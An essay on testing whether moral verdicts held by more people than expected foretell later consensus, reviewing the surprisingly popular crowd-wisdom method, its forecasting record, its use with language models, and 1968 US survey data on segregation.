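# Do surprisingly popular moral verdicts anticipate later moral consensus? Testing the idea on historical cases

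## What the test asks and how it would be run

A moral verdict is surprisingly popular when more people hold it than people expect. If 40% of a country condemns a practice but people there guess, on average, that only 25% do, condemnation is surprisingly popular, even though most people still accept the practice. The term comes from research on collective judgment. In 2017 Dražen Prelec, John McCoy and Sebastian Seung proposed in *Nature* that the best answer a group can give is the one whose support most exceeds what the group predicted. MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* describes the procedure as asking people what they think the right answer is and what they think popular opinion will be, then comparing the two. The rule does well on questions of fact, where a minority often knows both the answer and the mistake that other people will make. A researcher could test it on past moral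 questions by checking whether, for example, a verdict that was surprisingly popular in 1960 had become the common verdict by 1990. No published study appears to have run that test from start to finish.

The test uses past cases because moral questions have no answer key. Someone with a method for finding state capitals can check its results in an atlas. The philosopher Sarah McGrath argued that disputed moral questions have no comparable "independent check", itself free of serious controversy, that shows who is getting them right. Long study has not brought philosophers to agree, either. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) sets out her argument and disputes part of it. The lack of a check matters most when people want advice. As *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* (Cholbi, 2018) points out, a layperson who defers to an expert has given up on fully evaluating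 the evidence herself. She needs another reason to trust the expert, and a record of past successes is hard to establish when nobody can check the expert's answers.

Researchers have often used opinion surveys to test the ethics of machines. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects that such benchmarks treat survey data as a proxy for moral facts, so an algorithm appears more ethical the closer it comes to the aggregate opinion. Under this scoring, a judge who correctly disagrees with the majority loses marks.

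Moral change looks like a way out, a key that arrives late. Opinion on some questions has moved so far that the majority of one period is a small minority in another, and a method that had picked the later majority in advance would have something to show for itself. (Whether a later majority is thereby right is a separate dispute.)

### Verdicts, predictions and the gap

A verdict is a respondent's own answer to a moral question, such as "this practice is wrong". A meta-prediction, a word that McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, use, is the respondent's estimate of how other people will answer the same question. The meta-prediction gap, or simply the gap, is the difference between the two in the whole group:

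gap = share of people who hold the verdict − average share predicted to hold it

In the invented case above, the gap for condemnation is 40 − 25 = +15 points. Suppose that three decades later 70% of the same country condemns the practice. Condemnation is then the later consensus, meaning a verdict that a stated share of a stated population holds at a stated later date. The gap rule scores a hit because it predicts the verdict with the positive gap, while the majority rule scores a miss because it predicts the verdict most people held at the start.

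With only two possible verdicts, the gaps are equal and opposite. Acceptance stood at 60% and people expected 75%, so its gap is −15 and the gap for rejection is +15. The gap rule and the majority rule therefore select different verdicts only when people overestimate the size of the majority. When people underestimate it, both rules select the same verdict, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the gap is the better guide.

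The average prediction also combines different predictions from the two camps, because people tend to think their own answer is more common than those who disagree think it is. McCoy and Prelec cite a study in which about half of the undergraduates surveyed said they would wear a sign reading "Repent" around campus. Those students predicted that 61% of others would do so, while those who refused predicted 30%. In the invented country, those who condemn the practice might predict 34% and those who accept it 19%, which gives the average of 25% (0.4 × 34 + 0.6 × 19). Even those who condemn it would then be underestimating their own share, which is 40%.

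The choice of average can change which answers count as surprising. Schoenegger (2021), in *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge*, works through an older score of Prelec's that rewards "surprisingly common" answers. The score is the logarithm of an answer's actual share divided by the geometric mean of its predicted shares. In Schoenegger's toy example, two people out of five prefer John Locke to Mary Astell as a philosopher, and the five predict 65%, 30%, 20%, 55% and 30% for Locke. Both answers score above zero, because Locke's 40% exceeds a geometric mean of 36.45% and Astell's 60% exceeds one of 57.29%. With the ordinary mean, neither answer is surprising, because the mean prediction for Locke is exactly his actual share of 40%. Researchers testing the gap between actual and predicted shares therefore have to choose the ordinary mean in advance.

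### The steps

1. Choose the questions and a start date. The list must include questions on which opinion stood still or turned back, because a list of famous reforms would reward any rule that always bets on reform. Taking every moral question from some survey of the period would be one way to stop the outcome from steering the choice.
2. Collect verdicts and meta-predictions from people, or from models, that know nothing of what came later. People today who try to imagine the past are subject to hindsight bias, the tendency to find a known outcome more foreseeable than it was. A language model has a related problem, contamination, if later facts or values have reached it through its training text.
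3. Compute the gap for each question, with its margin of error. In a sample of 1,000 people the standard error on a 40% share is about 1.5 points before one counts the error in the predictions, so a gap of 15 points means something and a gap of 2 probably does not.
4. Fix the scoring date, the population and the threshold for a later consensus (60% of adults in the same country after thirty years, say) before anyone looks at the later record.
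5. Compare the gap rule's hits with those of the baselines, which are simpler predictors such as the majority rule or an extension of the past trend.

Existing records are least likely to satisfy step 2, because a survey must have asked people both for their own verdicts and for predictions of how the same population would answer. McCoy and Prelec asked gallery professionals and MIT students to guess the prices of artworks and to predict both groups' guesses, but used only each group's predictions about itself. A historical survey that asked city dwellers to estimate national opinion would fail step 2 unless its verdicts also came from the whole nation.

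The predictions must also carry some information. If everybody predicts 50% on every question because they have no better guess, the verdict with the positive gap is always the majority verdict. MIT News quotes the economist Aurélien Baillon on this weakness, and McCoy and Prelec also acknowledge it.

People can answer both kinds of question about morals. Schoenegger asked 402 people online about seven philosophical items, including one on whether torture is permissible and one on moral responsibility. The 211 people in one group also predicted how the others would answer, and were told that an algorithm was assessing their honesty and that the top third would get a £1 bonus. This group's answers differed significantly from the control group's on four items. The torture and responsibility items were not among the four, though Schoenegger warns against drawing conclusions from which topics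 showed a difference. The study has the right data for steps 2 and 3, but it was not about forecasting and nobody can score it yet.

An analyst who takes step 4 late could bias the result. Opinion can cross a threshold and come back, so a verdict may be a consensus on one scoring date but not on another. The choice of population matters as much. Sherman read a 2014 Gallup poll as showing that Americans were rather evenly divided on whether homosexuality is morally acceptable, with a slight lean toward tolerance. In the same article he guessed, without good polling data, that a significant majority of people worldwide opposed same-sex marriage. An analyst free to choose the population afterwards could often find one that agrees with the forecast.

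The baselines in step 5 are needed to judge whether a hit is informative. Suppose that condemnation in the invented country had already risen from 30% to 40% in the decade before the survey. Extending that trend in a straight line gives 70% three decades after the survey, without using any meta-predictions. The gap adds information only if it predicts better than the straight line over many questions, and the most informative cases are those in which the two predict change in opposite directions.

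A simple count of hits can mislead here. If condemnation won on 16 of 20 questions, a rule that always says "condemnation will win" is right 80% of the time and has noticed nothing. McCoy and Prelec met the same difficulty with unbalanced sets of factual questions, and reported Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

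For the rule that always predicts "condemnation", observed agreement and chance agreement are both 0.8, so kappa is zero. They also used the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability forecast. It would suit a version of the test that uses the gap to estimate the probability of later consensus instead of giving a yes or no.

### When there is only one judge

A gap in the ordinary sense requires a crowd, because a single person or language model has no share of respondents to compare with a prediction. But a single judge can still give a verdict and predict how people will judge. A verdict is dissenting when the judge who gives it predicts that most people will reject it. Prelec explained the method, as MIT News reports, by saying that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention", and this idea applies to a single judge with little change.

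Dissenting verdicts matter for language models because the usual tests have a defect. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar observe in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether a model's answers match human judgments. A model that has only learned to predict the human judges' answers can pass such a test perfectly. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) call this the facsimile problem: a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. When a model's verdict matches its prediction of the judges' verdict, an observer cannot tell judgment from imitation. The verdict and the prediction differ only when the model dissents. If its dissents kept turning into the later consensus, imitation of contemporary opinion could not explain this pattern.

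The closest existing data come from *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), which gave each of six models 1,296 prompts about witnessing a crime. The prompts varied the severity of the crime and how close the witness was to the culprit. Each asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people would report it, or whether the model itself would. In every model, the median rate of "yes" to the question about rightness exceeded 0.9. The rate was much lower for predictions of what people do, and it fell as the witness's relationship to the culprit became closer. For example, o3-mini answered that it is right to report a best friend for burgling a house, but that people don't do so. The models' answers about what they would do themselves followed their moral verdicts more closely than their predictions about people.

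That divergence is not yet a dissenting verdict. People may well agree that they ought to report a friend and still fail to do it, in which case the model's moral opinion is ordinary. The question in the prompt would have to be what share of people would *say* that reporting is right.

The test should check that a model's verdict is stable. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) takes the model's most probable answer as its judgment, draws eight more answers at random, and excludes the scenario if most of those disagree with the first. (The "judgment–action gap" in that paper is the difference between what a model judges and what it does, not the gap measured here.) The verdict and the prediction should also come from separate sessions, so that the model does not adjust one to suit the other. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) resets the model's context between scenarios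 for a similar reason.

Even when a model consistently disagrees with the public, the cause may be ordinary. The relational-dilemmas study suggests that the training that makes models well-behaved may favour prescriptive rules over social realism. A model could disagree with the public because it is imitating its developers, who taught it a stricter code. It could also be wrong. Later consensus helps to tell these cases apart only if the test includes dissents that never caught on as well as those that did.

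### Three claims that a good score might support

If the gap rule beats its baselines, one could conclude that the gap predicts changes of opinion, that it reveals hidden knowledge, or that it reveals moral truth. These conclusions need very different evidence.

The claim about prediction is the most modest, and it could be true for mundane reasons. One is perception lag. If condemnation of a practice has been rising by one point a year and people's picture of public opinion is 15 years out of date, actual condemnation will be 15 points higher than people think. The gap is then a symptom of a change already under way. Another is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members think. People who learn that their private view is common may start to voice it, and opinion shifts though nobody has learned anything about the practice.

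If the gap reveals hidden knowledge, the people who hold the surprisingly popular verdict know something relevant that the others lack. McCoy and Prelec's model makes this assumption, since each respondent receives a private signal about the actual state of the world. In moral disputes the knowledge might be quite ordinary. Sherman notes that McGrath concedes abolitionists had good reason to think financial interests in the slave trade skewed their opponents' moral judgment. He adds that widespread misinformation about race supported slavery in the American South. The claim is testable because researchers can investigate this kind of bias and false belief without first settling the moral question. But testing it requires evidence about what the respondents knew, as well as a count of how often surprisingly popular verdicts matched later consensus.

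The claim about moral truth needs further support. Someone can accept that the gap forecasts opinion without believing in moral truths. Those who do believe in them can hold that a correct verdict may never catch on, or that a whole society may come to agree on an error. A successful forecast is therefore evidence that a verdict is true only for people who already have a reason to think the later consensus more likely to be right than the earlier one.

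The closest published framework, *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), conflates prediction with truth. It fine-tunes Llama 3 on historical text to build language models for each of nine centuries, from the 13th to the 21st. Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so contamination is a worry from the start. In one task, PG-Predict, an algorithm sees preferences evolve century by century and produces a model, whose values are compared with those of the later centuries on 19 dimensions. Closer matches score higher, with more weight on the far future. The score doesn't use meta-predictions, so it provides no evidence about the gap. *ProgressGym* calls the score a "measure of progress", but an algorithm that correctly predicted a lasting turn for the worse would score as well as one that predicted an improvement.

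## The surprisingly popular rule on questions with known answers

The idea that a surprisingly popular answer reflects hidden knowledge comes from questions such as whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, put that question to 33 people from MIT, and most of them answered yes. The capital is Harrisburg, but many people remember only that Philadelphia is a large and historic city. Those who said yes expected almost everyone to agree, while those who said no expected to be in the minority, since people who have heard of Harrisburg usually know how tempting the wrong answer is. The actual share of yes answers was high but lower than both groups predicted, which made "no" surprisingly popular.

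*Testing the ability of the surprisingly popular method to predict NFL games* (Lee, Danileiko and Vi, 2018) gives figures from the same research for a similar question, whether Seattle is the capital of Washington (the capital is Olympia). In that case, 68% of respondents said yes, but on average they predicted that 89% would, so the gap for "yes" is −21 points.

The rule can favour a majority answer as well as a minority one. When people judged whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, more of them said yes than the group predicted, so the rule selected the majority answer, which was correct. Prelec told Scientific American's *Hive Mind* that minorities can be "wildly off-bat". He relies instead on a hierarchy of knowledge, in which "the expert knows what the non-expert will think" but the non-expert doesn't know what the expert will think.

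### A model of the crowd

Prelec and his co-authors explain the rule with a model of ideal voters. The world is in one of two states, A or B, and nobody knows which. Everyone starts from the same prior, the probability of each state based on common knowledge. Each person then receives a private signal, a piece of evidence that is more likely in one state than in the other. People use their signal to vote for the state they now think more probable and to predict how the others will vote.

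McCoy and Prelec use a small example to show how a majority of such people can be wrong. States A and B are equally likely beforehand. Signal a has a probability of 0.8 in state A and 0.7 in state B, so signal b has a probability of 0.2 in A and 0.3 in B. The true state is B.

1. Each person updates by Bayes' rule. Someone with signal a gives state A a probability of (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.533 and votes A. Someone with signal b gives it (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.4 and votes B.
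2. Since the truth is B, 70% of people receive signal a. The vote is 70% for A and 30% for B, and the majority is wrong.
3. Everyone knows that A would get 80% of the vote in state A and 70% in state B, and weighs the two figures by how probable each state now seems. An A voter predicts 0.533 × 80 + 0.467 × 70 = 75.3% for A. A B voter predicts 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 70 = 74%.
4. The average prediction for A is 0.7 × 75.3 + 0.3 × 74 = 74.9%.
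5. The gap for A is 70 − 74.9 = −4.9 points, and the gap for B is +4.9. B is surprisingly popular and correct.

If A had been correct, 80% would have voted for it, more than the average prediction of 75.1%, so the rule would have chosen A. The majority votes for A whether or not A is correct, so the majority vote alone can't show which answer is correct. In effect, the rule raises the share of votes A needs from 50% to 75%.

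The proof for the general case uses the same steps. People who vote for B give it a probability of 60%, above the prior of 50%. By Bayes' rule, this is possible only if votes for B are more common when B is true (here 30%) than when it is false (20%). Each person's prediction of B's share is a weighted average of those two figures, so it is below 30% unless the person is certain that B is true. The average prediction is therefore below the actual share of 30%.

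Prelec and colleagues prove this under the following assumptions:

- There are two possible states, and people vote on which of them is the actual one.
- Everyone shares the same prior and knows how common each signal would be in each state.
- Given the state, the signals are independent draws from one distribution.
- People update by Bayes' rule, vote by a common cutoff, and report their votes and predictions honestly.
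- The crowd is infinitely large, and not everyone in it votes for the correct answer.

The size of the crowd matters a lot when the gap is small. With only 30 people in the worked example, 23 or more would receive signal a by chance about 28% of the time, and the rule would then choose A.

Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the answer, even with ideal voters. They construct two questions on which two-thirds of voters say yes with a confidence of 2/3 and one-third say no with a confidence of 5/6. In their model of Philadelphia, common knowledge leans towards yes, voters predict 81% yes on average, and the answer is no. In their model of Columbia, common knowledge leans towards no, voters predict 42% yes on average, and the answer is yes. Many old polls recorded how strongly people held a view, but this can't replace a missing prediction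 of how others would answer.

### The 2017 studies

The published tests cover 490 items, counting a question once for each group that judged it. Three groups (51 business students at MIT, 32 Princeton students and 33 people from MIT) each judged 50 statements, one for each US state, claiming that the state's most populous city is its capital. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, 39 people judged 80 statements of general knowledge. Twenty-five dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in photographs were benign or malignant. Each doctor saw 60 of the 80 photographs, and biopsies had already settled the answers. Finally, 20 art professionals and 20 MIT graduate students without art training estimated the prices of 90 twentieth-century artworks, and the researchers scored whether each group put a work above or below $30,000.

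Over all 490 items, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. On items where the researchers also measured confidence, the rule made 24.2% fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though the second difference could be due to chance (p < 0.13). The paper reports 290 items with confidence measurements, but the studies it lists add up to 210, which is also the number McCoy and Prelec report.

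The results are good, but the questions suited the rule. In 33 of the 50 states the largest city is not the capital, so many of the statements could mislead people as the Philadelphia one does. For the general-knowledge set, the researchers used pilot surveys to pick statements so that the majority was wrong on about half. A rule that corrects majorities can help most where they are often wrong, and nobody knows how often they are wrong on moral questions. The 490 items also include the same capitals three times and the same artworks twice, so there are only 300 different questions.

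The result on general knowledge was probably weak because people had little idea what others would say, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority. The average prediction lay between 40% and 60% on 81% of those items, compared with 22% of items in the other studies.

The art study comes closer to what a moral test would need. When people saw an unfamiliar work, they relied on the common knowledge that expensive art is rare and guessed low. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of choosing the high category, but the majority of professionals chose it only 10% of the time, because the vote counted this common knowledge once for every person. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by lowering the share of votes needed for a "high" verdict from 50% to about 25%. The same problem could arise in a moral poll. If everyone starts by assuming that a customary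 practice is probably acceptable, the poll counts that assumption once for every respondent, and the few who have looked into the practice barely affect the result.

McCoy and Prelec also built a statistical version of the model and ran it on the same data, where it made 27% fewer errors than majority voting. Without the predictions, its output was almost identical to the vote shares (a median rank correlation of 0.995), so the improvement came from the predictions.

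Prelec and colleagues simulated ideal voters who were right 75% of the time individually and 86% of the time by majority vote. With 50 questions and 30 respondents, the surprisingly popular rule's advantage over the majority was statistically significant in only 40% of the simulated studies. A historical test with 20 moral questions would be even less likely to detect an advantage, though it might have more respondents.

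### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

Anticipating a later consensus means forecasting, and unlike a question about state capitals, a forecast has an answer that nobody can already know. Lee and colleagues ran the first test of the rule on forecasts, using the 256 regular-season games of American professional football in 2017–18. Each week they paid 100 people on Mechanical Turk to pick the winners, rate their confidence and estimate what percentage of others would agree. The main analysis used only people who called themselves "extremely knowledgeable", between 12 and 33 a week, which the researchers described as an exploratory choice. They first reported that the rule got 174 games right and beat every alternative. After they found a coding error, *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* lowered the count to 170, slightly below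 the simple majority. The rule did much worse when all participants were included.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues ran three preregistered studies, on football, the 2018 midterm elections and basketball, in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (2020). They identified experts using both a knowledge quiz and self-ratings. The statistical forecasts in the table come from the website FiveThirtyEight, and half points indicate ties.

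| Forecasters | Events | Majority right | Gap rule right | Statistical forecast right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues: self-rated experts | 256 football games | 172.5 | 170 | 164.5 |
| Rutchick and colleagues: all students | 216 football games | 116.5 | 111 | 134 |
| Same study: students with top quiz scores | 216 football games | 127.5 | 130 | 134 |
| Rutchick and colleagues: all online participants | 110 election races | 87 | 88 | 95 |
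| Same study: self-rated experts | 110 election races | 85 | 79 | 95 |
| Same study: perfect quiz scores | 110 election races | 87.5 | 91 | 95 |
| Rutchick and colleagues: basketball followers | 465 basketball games | 306.5 | 313 | 317 |

The rule helped a little when the forecasters demonstrably knew the subject. Across the two groups with high quiz scores and the basketball followers, it got 12.5 more events right than the majority out of 791, or about 1.6 percentage points. Among self-rated experts on politics, it did worse than the majority. This makes the rule harder to apply to moral questions, because many people consider themselves experts on them and there is no accepted quiz to test that expertise. A researcher could at best test people's knowledge of the facts about a practice.

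The FiveThirtyEight column resembles the trend baseline because its forecasts rely on past results or polls. Those forecasts beat the gap rule in all three of Rutchick and colleagues' studies but lost to it in the football season that Lee and colleagues studied.

The rule as stated treats a gap of 2 points like a gap of 20, so its pick can rest on thin evidence. When the Cleveland Browns played the Pittsburgh Steelers, 22% of people picked the Browns and people expected 20% to, so the rule picked the Browns, who lost. In the same season, 42% picked the Seattle Seahawks over the Philadelphia Eagles when people expected 34% to, and the rule correctly picked the Seahawks. People were also poor at estimating agreement, and in most groups their estimates had a correlation of only about 0.3 with actual agreement.

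All these forecasts were made about a week ahead at most, so they don't test whether a crowd has useful information about opinion thirty years later, after wars, court rulings and inventions that its members could not foresee.

### Crowds of language models

Later work has extended the rule to other kinds of answers and crowds. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, adapted it to questions where people rank several options. In their Mechanical Turk experiment, the adapted rule beat classical voting methods even with only a little information about predictions. Their questions still had correct rankings to score the results against.

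Language models are a tempting crowd because they are cheap to poll, and there is some reason to think they can forecast. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers could not statistically distinguish the median forecast of 12 models from that of 925 people. The experiment had only 31 questions, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

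The rule itself has done poorly with language models. In *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?*, Liu had four models judge 871 code review items and tried several variants of the truth serum, Prelec's older score for surprisingly common answers. Every variant was about one percentage point less accurate than a plain majority vote. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) offers the explanation that models show much less of the systematic bias that the rule exploits in human crowds, so a method gains more from pooling what the models have in common.

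Models also violate the assumption of independent signals. Liu points out that they largely share their training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and models from the same developer. If the same text misled all of them, polling more of them adds votes but no evidence. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from polling models on five benchmarks, even with 25 times the computation of a single answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently a later version of that work, includes forecasting tasks and explains that the models often agree and often make the same mistakes.

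This counts against treating ten models as ten independent judges, though a researcher could still treat one model as a single judge and track its dissents over time.

### The assumptions applied to a moral question

Human crowds have their own ways of breaking the assumptions, and moral questions put a strain on each of them.

Take the requirement of two possible answers. Polls on moral questions often offer three or more, such as "always wrong", "sometimes wrong" and "never wrong", and then more than one answer can be surprisingly popular. For such cases Prelec and colleagues replace the gap with a score:

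score of answer k = share voting k × sum over all answers i of (share that k voters predict for i ÷ share that i voters predict for k)

In the worked example, A scores 0.7 × (1 + 24.7/74) = 0.93 and B scores 0.3 × (1 + 74/24.7) = 1.2, so B wins again. The score depends on the further assumption that the people who choose an answer give it more probability than anyone else does. It also requires a survey that recorded each camp's predictions separately for every answer. An analyst who merges three answers into two to avoid the problem has to decide how to merge them in advance, since different mergers can produce different winners.

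The shared prior is harder to defend. McCoy and Prelec grant that people never share one exactly, even on factual questions. For state capitals, the prior their model inferred correlated moderately (0.48 to 0.55) with how often web pages mention the city together with the state, so the prior may be little more than familiarity. On a moral question, two camps may start from different scriptures or different ideas of what morality is for. Suppose 30% of a country belongs to a church that forbids gambling, and only its members condemn gambling. Members correctly predict that 30% of the country condemns it, while everyone else predicts 15%. The average prediction is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 15 = 19.5%. Condemnation is then surprisingly popular by 10.5 points only because outsiders underestimate the size of the church, though nobody has learned anything about gambling.

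One worry about signals is that they may not be independent. A thousand people who took their view from the same three newspapers don't provide a thousand independent signals. Another is what would count as a signal on a moral question. It might be a visit to a prison, a conversation with someone the practice affects, or an argument in a book. The model assumes that each signal is more likely in one state than in the other, and that people know which state it favours. People therefore have to read such evidence correctly, and skilful propaganda can make them misread it. This requirement is weaker than the usual one for majority voting, which is that the average voter is right more often than not. But Prelec and colleagues accept that misleading evidence can lead the rule to a wrong answer.

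The model also requires people to know how many would condemn the practice if it were *not* wrong. The equivalent is easy to imagine for Philadelphia, because Pennsylvania could have chosen a different capital. But many philosophers hold that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise. If so, the same practice with the same effects could not have had a different moral status. The counterfactual would then have to mean something like "for all we know, the practice is acceptable", as when a mathematician considers that an unproved conjecture may be false. The calculation would still work, but it is much less clear what people would base their estimates on.

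The rule can still work when predictions depart from the ideal. If people ignore the state they think less likely, A voters in the worked example predict 80% for A and B voters predict 70%. The average is 77%, and B still wins. Blind guesses are more damaging, because once about a fifth of the crowd guesses "50%", the average for A drops below 70% and the rule wrongly chooses A. Moral opinion adds an error that the model leaves out, because people judge the public mood from the law, the press and whoever speaks loudest. Where dissenters keep quiet, the result can be pluralistic ignorance, which produces a positive gap without any hierarchy of knowledge.

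Respondents have no reason to hide their answer to a question about Harrisburg, but an honest answer to a moral question can lose them friends or a job. In the invented country where 40% condemn a practice and people predict 25%, suppose that a quarter of the condemners hide their view from the pollster. The poll records 30%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 5. If people are instead embarrassed to admit that they accept the practice, the poll overstates condemnation and the gap looks too large. People committed to one answer may also distort their predictions. Prelec and colleagues warn that a respondent can help an option to win by predicting an implausibly low vote for it. They suggest paying people under the truth serum to discourage this, but such payments can't be added to a survey from 1960.

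The rule can select only verdicts that somebody already holds. If everyone in a society accepts a practice, the rule cannot select the verdict that the practice is wrong, even if later generations come to hold it.

### Moral truth or future opinion

When the question is moral, the hidden state could be the moral truth (whether the practice is wrong) or future opinion (whether most people will condemn the practice in thirty years).

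If the state is the moral truth, the survey has the right form, because people vote directly on the hidden state, whether the practice is wrong. (Someone who doubts moral realism, the view that such truths hold whatever anyone thinks, could substitute "what well-informed people would conclude".) A researcher can then look for the hierarchy that Prelec describes, using data from a single year and without waiting for a later consensus. The test is whether better-informed people hold the surprisingly popular verdict more often, and whether they predict the opinions of the less informed better than the less informed predict theirs. If both are true, the dissenters look more like the people who knew about Harrisburg. This would not be proof, because two people can know all the same facts about a practice and still judge it differently.

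If the hidden state is future opinion, the usual moral survey does not fit the theorem, which covers people who vote on the hidden state itself. Someone who says "gambling is wrong" is giving her own view, and she may still expect most of the public to accept gambling in 2056. To match the theorem, researchers would have to ask "Will most adults in this country call gambling wrong in thirty years?" and then ask what share of respondents will say yes. The football and election studies used this format.

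A researcher can still use today's moral verdicts to forecast, but must also assume that more people condemn a practice today in a world where condemnation is going to win than in one where it isn't. This is plausible because opinion often moves in one direction for decades, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. It also relies on the same momentum as forecasting by extending a straight line through past polls. The evidence for this reading is therefore how well the gap predicts later opinion compared with that line, regardless of what the dissenters knew.

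A new survey could ask the same people both pairs of questions, one about verdicts and one about forecasts. If the gap in their forecasts anticipated later opinion as well as the gap in their verdicts did, the verdicts would have added nothing to the forecasts. If the verdicts did better, people's moral judgments would have contained information about later opinion that their forecasts missed, and researchers would have a reason to look for its source. Historical surveys almost never asked people to forecast moral opinion decades ahead, so work on past cases has to rely on the verdicts and the extra premise.

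## Racial segregation in the United States, 1968

In the autumn of 1968, interviewers across the United States asked people whether they favoured racial segregation, and how many of the white people in their area did. The Supreme Court had ruled against segregated public schools in 1954, but nobody yet knew where white opinion would settle. Few surveys of the period come so close to providing both verdicts and meta-predictions. In 1975, the sociologist Hubert O'Gorman compared the two sets of answers and concluded that white Americans greatly overestimated other whites' support for segregation.

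The interviews were part of the *1968 Time Series Study* by the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of American voters. Interviewers visited people at home from 6 September until the election in November, and completed 1,557 interviews out of 2,011 eligible cases (77%). O'Gorman's comparison left out Black respondents, so the gap describes only white opinion. About nine in ten people in national samples of the time were white. If we treat the white respondents as a simple random sample, a percentage based on all of them has a standard error of at most 1.3 points.

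Interviewers first asked how many Black people in the area favoured desegregation (*VAR CF0821 DO MOST BLACKS FAVOR DESEGREGATION*). They then asked how many white people in the area favoured "strict segregation of the races". *VAR CF0820 DO MOST WHITES FAVOR SEGREGATION* (Mebane, 2003) lists five possible answers: all, most, about half, less than half, or none. Finally, interviewers asked respondents "What about you?" and offered a choice of desegregation, strict segregation or "something in between" (Mebane, 2003, *VAR CF0815 DOES R FAVOR SEGREGATION*).

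*Symbolic Racism* (Sniderman and Tetlock, 1986) reports that only a minority of Americans favoured strict segregation, but that people exaggerated how many others did, "often by a factor of two or more". Rejection of strict segregation therefore looks surprisingly popular. The gap is harder to calculate, however, because the survey asked people whether a majority of those around them favoured strict segregation, not what share did.

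### From perceived majorities to a gap

Subtracting the share of people who think most whites favour segregation from the share who actually favour it can give a large difference even when nobody is mistaken. Suppose 40% of whites in every area favour segregation and everyone knows it. Nobody answers "most", so the subtraction gives 40 − 0 = +40. If the true figure is 60% and everyone knows it, everybody answers "most", and the subtraction gives 60 − 100 = −40.

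A better method turns each answer into a predicted share. Take an invented sample in which 20% favour strict segregation. When asked about the whites around them, 5% answer "none", 40% "less than half", 15% "about half", 35% "most" and 5% "all". If those answers stand for 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, then:

average prediction = 0.05 × 0 + 0.40 × 25 + 0.15 × 50 + 0.35 × 75 + 0.05 × 100 = 48.75%

gap for strict segregation = 20 − 48.75 = −28.75 points

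The choice of 25 and 75 is arbitrary, since "less than half" could mean anything from 1 to 49% and "most" anything from 51 to 99%. With the lowest values the gap is about −11 points, and with the highest it is about −47. Its size is therefore very uncertain, but in this example it is negative across the whole range.

Anyone who answers "most" or "all" is predicting more than 50%, so the average prediction must be more than half the share of people who give those answers. If that share is at least twice the share who favour strict segregation, the gap for strict segregation must be negative. Sniderman and Tetlock's "factor of two or more" would meet this condition if it compares those two shares.

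Respondents were asked about opinion "in this area", but their average prediction is still comparable with the national verdict. A national sample draws respondents from all over the country, so the true shares in their areas average out to roughly the national share. A white respondent in a strongly segregationist county could correctly answer "most" even though segregationists were a minority nationally, but the number of whites in such areas was limited. If 20% of whites nationally favoured strict segregation, at most 40% could have lived in areas where half or more did.

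The missing middle option is a more serious problem, because respondents could choose "something in between" for themselves but not for their neighbours. Suppose that 20% want strict segregation, 40% want something in between and 40% want desegregation. A respondent who knows these figures exactly but counts the middle group as segregationists will predict 60% support for strict segregation, which produces a gap of −40 points. The negative sign is reliable only if most respondents took the word "strict" literally.

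### How the two camps erred

Supporters and opponents of segregation made different mistakes about how many people agreed with them. Sniderman and Tetlock report that racially intolerant whites overestimated the number, while tolerant whites underestimated it. Fields and Schuman (1976), using survey data from Detroit, found that people tended to attribute their own opinions to others. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, cites their study as an early demonstration of "conservative lags", a form of perception lag.

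As an invented example, suppose that the 20% of whites who favour strict segregation predict that 70% of whites do, and everyone else predicts 45%. The average prediction is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 45 = 50%. The 25-point difference between the camps is false consensus, the tendency to think other people resemble oneself. The average is also 30 points too high, which is pluralistic ignorance. Miller stresses that the two can occur together, because false consensus concerns how predictions vary with people's own views, while pluralistic ignorance concerns an error that the whole group shares.

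Both camps in this example underestimate opposition to segregation, as Prelec's model predicts they would if opposition were the correct answer. The direction of the errors in 1968 is therefore consistent with hidden knowledge, but also with people simply misjudging their neighbours' views.

### Silence and public conformity

Psychologists had described this kind of misreading decades earlier. Daniel Katz and his teacher Floyd Allport introduced the term pluralistic ignorance in 1931, in a study of students at Syracuse University. Most white fraternity members privately told Katz that they had no personal objection to admitting students from racial minorities, yet most consistently voted to keep them out. Other answers in the survey showed why. The members who were willing to admit them were a majority but believed that they were a minority. (The same research contained evidence of false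 consensus. As Ross and colleagues (1977) point out, students who admitted to more cheating also estimated that more of their fellow students cheated.)

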